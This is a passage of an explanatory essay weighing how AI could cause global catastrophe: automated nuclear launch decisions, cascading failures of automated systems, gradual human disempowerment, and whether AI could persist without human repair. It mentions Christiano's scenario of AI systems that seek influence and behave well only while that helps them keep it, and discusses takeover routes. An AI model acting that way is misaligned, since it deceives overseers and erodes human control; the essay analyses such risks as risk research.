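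A well-designed program could have applied Petrov's rule about the number of missiles, but engineers cannot easily know which other rules it needs. Nobody has records of a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train and test the AI on simulations. If the simulator left out sunlight on clouds, the AI would be neither trained nor tested on it, just as a reactor AI would not be trained or tested on leaking seals if its simulator left those out. After a launch, there would also be no safeguard like a relief valve, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

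There have been other close calls like the alarm of 1983. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, a commission of the medical journal The Lancet counted 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one every three years. None ended in nuclear war, but this does not prove that people are reliable. By the rule used earlier for test hours, 21 successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14 per cent per close call. The events also differed greatly in seriousness, and the record may be biased because a failure might have left nobody to compile it.

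The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system closer to full autonomy, to order a retaliatory strike if a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985 and used no AI. According to people who worked on it, the designers considered making it fully automatic but left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

In a joint statement in 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. These are political statements, not treaties, and they give no country a way to inspect another's command system.

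Governments may even have a reason to break them. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government could then be tempted to delegate the launch decision so that its enemies believe its threats. The paper also cites Johnson's argument that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that help rivals avoid war.

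Payne placed leading AI models in simulated nuclear crises and observed what they chose to do. Earlier researchers had mostly theorised about how AI would behave in such crises or surveyed people about it. A simulation can show how a model reasons about escalation, but it cannot establish how often the model would choose a nuclear strike in reality, because no one dies in a simulation, the designer decides which options the model has, and the model may treat the crisis as a game. The simulations are also a poor guide to a system like the one in 1983, which had to distinguish sunlight from rockets rather than bargain with an enemy.

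AI could also raise the danger at points other than the launch order. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* outlines six ways AI systems used in, around or against nuclear forces and their command systems could make escalation more likely. A government could therefore keep its promise to leave the final decision to a person and still let AI influence what that person believes.

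Whether a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe is disputed. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, and might rebuild. The Lancet commission says that nuclear war has "extinction potential", though the journal's accompanying editorial calls the likelihood low. It points to a famine that would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. That is strong evidence that a nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, but a famine could affect every region without killing everyone in any of them. Permanent collapse is harder to rule out than extinction because it depends on what the survivors could rebuild, which RAND's numbers do not measure.

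An AI with authority over nuclear weapons is still the clearest exception to the argument. It could be as fixed and isolated as the one at the reactor, and the harm would be global. Its owner can avoid this risk by not connecting the AI to the weapons.

### Dependence on automation

No single owner can make that kind of decision if the danger comes from the combined effect of thousands of ordinary systems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described such a case in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In his scenario, automated systems have taken over much of the work of companies, governments and armed forces. A local shock, such as a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, puts a few of them in conditions they were not trained for. They fail and worsen the disturbance, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions until society can no longer recover.

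In Christiano's version, some of the systems have also learned to seek influence, and behave well only while doing so helps them keep it. The chain of failures could happen without influence-seeking, because it needs only controllers that affect each other physically and share gaps in their training. The grid failures in Britain and Spain show that such chains occur even without AI, and none of the devices involved had to modify itself or exchange messages with the others. Preventing AI systems from modifying themselves or communicating freely would therefore not rule out the scenario.

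Keeping models fixed could even slow the recovery. A model that cannot cope with the new conditions will keep failing until its developers train a new version, and the computers, electricity and staff needed for that may be scarce.

Whether people get through the failure depends on a race between repairs and supplies:

$$t_{\text{restore}} < t_{\text{supplies}}.$$

If a city's water pumps fail and it has enough stored water for three days, it can get through if engineers restart the pumps by hand in two days. If nobody has worked the pumps by hand for 20 years, the job may take two weeks. Automation can lengthen recovery by letting skills disappear, and shrink reserves by making it cheaper to deliver goods just before people need them. In the Iberian blackout, operators restored power within 16 hours, with working grids in France and Morocco to draw on. If grids failed in every country at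 once, operators would have no working grid to draw on.

Christiano's scenario is hypothetical, and its last step is the weakest. Many people in poorer countries grow much of their own food with little machinery, so they would lose less than people in a highly automated city. A long global failure might kill billions of people without ending the species or making it impossible to rebuild. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes deep uncertainty in research on the subject, and it is hard to see how anyone could test whether a collapse would be permanent. The scenario is therefore a much better argument for catastrophic harm than for existential catastrophe.

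The danger also depends on how heavily people rely on AI. At present, Yokkaichi's operators can switch off their AI and work the two valves themselves, as they did before. A country that required every essential plant to keep a manual option, and made staff practise using it, could interrupt Christiano's sequence before it became irreversible.

### Gradual loss of control

Human control could also disappear without any accident, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, these institutions will need people less and so have less reason to serve them.

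Today, workers at farms, power stations and docks can go on strike, and a government has to listen because the country would soon run short of food and electricity. If machines did all of this work, people could no longer put pressure on the government this way. The government could also tax the companies that own the machines, much as some oil-producing states live on oil revenue, and so depend less on its citizens' consent.

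Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, which could then speed up the replacement of workers. No single AI system has to plan this or become suddenly more capable. Each replacement may make sense for the company that chooses it.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar sequence in which people transfer authority to AI, their influence shrinks, and they finally lose every realistic way of getting it back. They stress that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss is existential only if all of these are permanently lost.

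Some experts support the idea, though mostly as a worry. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described a gradual erosion of human agency and judgement as societies delegate more decisions. At an event described in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux compared AI to climate change and called it a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that would not require superintelligence. Another panellist, Jonathan Welburn, feared a world in which the owners of capital hold all the new technology and make all the decisions. He expected this to be temporary, though possibly harmful for generations.

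The main disagreement is about permanence. People have recovered political rights from rulers who had most of the wealth and all of the weapons, but those rulers still needed other people to farm, fight and keep order. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which rulers no longer have that need, so earlier recoveries are a doubtful guide. But if the owners of the machines still control them, some people have kept their influence over the future. A small group's permanent rule would be terrible for everyone else, but it would count as a loss of human control only if the group's own decisions had also ceased to matter.

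Gradual disempowerment does not require self-modification, because companies can replace one fixed model with a more capable one every year. It also requires less communication than a takeover. A model that schedules trains or sets a power station's output can exchange only approved data with approved partners and still replace the people who did the job. The cultural part of the argument does depend on communication, because an AI cannot otherwise shape what people read and believe. Restricting communication would therefore slow disempowerment in politics and culture but hardly affect it in factories.

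The scenario also depends little on how much physical control a particular machine has. A perfectly safe reactor controller would contribute to it as much as a dangerous one, and perhaps more, because owners are more willing to delegate to systems that work.

### Machines that need people

The best reason to doubt that AI could permanently replace humanity is that machines depend on people for electricity, spare parts and repairs. RAND, as quoted by The Sociable, says that once enough people had died in a pandemic, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", and the AI would then be unable to hunt for survivors.

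Machines might not last long without repair. If a site needs 100 machines to keep running, and each one fails once in five years on average, the first failure comes after about

$$\frac{5 \times 365}{100} \approx 18\ \text{days}.$$

Spare machines would let an AI run longer without people, but they wear out too, and the power stations and chip factories they depend on need thousands of other machines. To run for years on its own, the AI would need to control a large part of the world's industry.

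This is a good objection to stories in which an AI deliberately exterminates people and carries on alone, but it is much weaker against the three routes above. A nuclear launch takes minutes, so it would not matter if the AI that ordered it stopped working a week later. In Christiano's scenario, the machines' failure is the disaster. In a gradual loss of control, people stay alive and can keep doing the repairs, as employees of institutions they no longer influence.

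Progress in robotics could weaken the objection, because robots might take over the maintenance. RAND thinks an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire or persuade people anyway. One of its readers thinks drones may already be good enough to spread a disease. But RAND's third condition requires skills like replacing a bearing in a power station, which is far harder than spraying a liquid from the air.

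The tests of robot models described earlier suggest how far there is to go. The best of them succeeded on about 97 or 98 per cent of standard simulated tasks, but on only about 61 per cent when the camera or the arm's starting position changed. If a repair takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a robot that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes the repair with a chance of

$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\%.$$

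If a robot gets 61 per cent of steps right, its chance of finishing such a repair at the first attempt is about one in 20,000. A robot that can notice a mistake and try again would do better, and the models are improving. Even so, to finish 99 per cent of such repairs at the first attempt, a robot would need to get about 99.95 per cent of steps right, often while working in damaged buildings unlike anything in its training.

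Better robots elsewhere would not help an AI confined to one reactor, because it could not give them orders. But they would make society more dependent on automation. A company with reliable repair robots will train fewer people to do repairs, and after a few decades there may be nobody who can restart its pumps when the robots fail.
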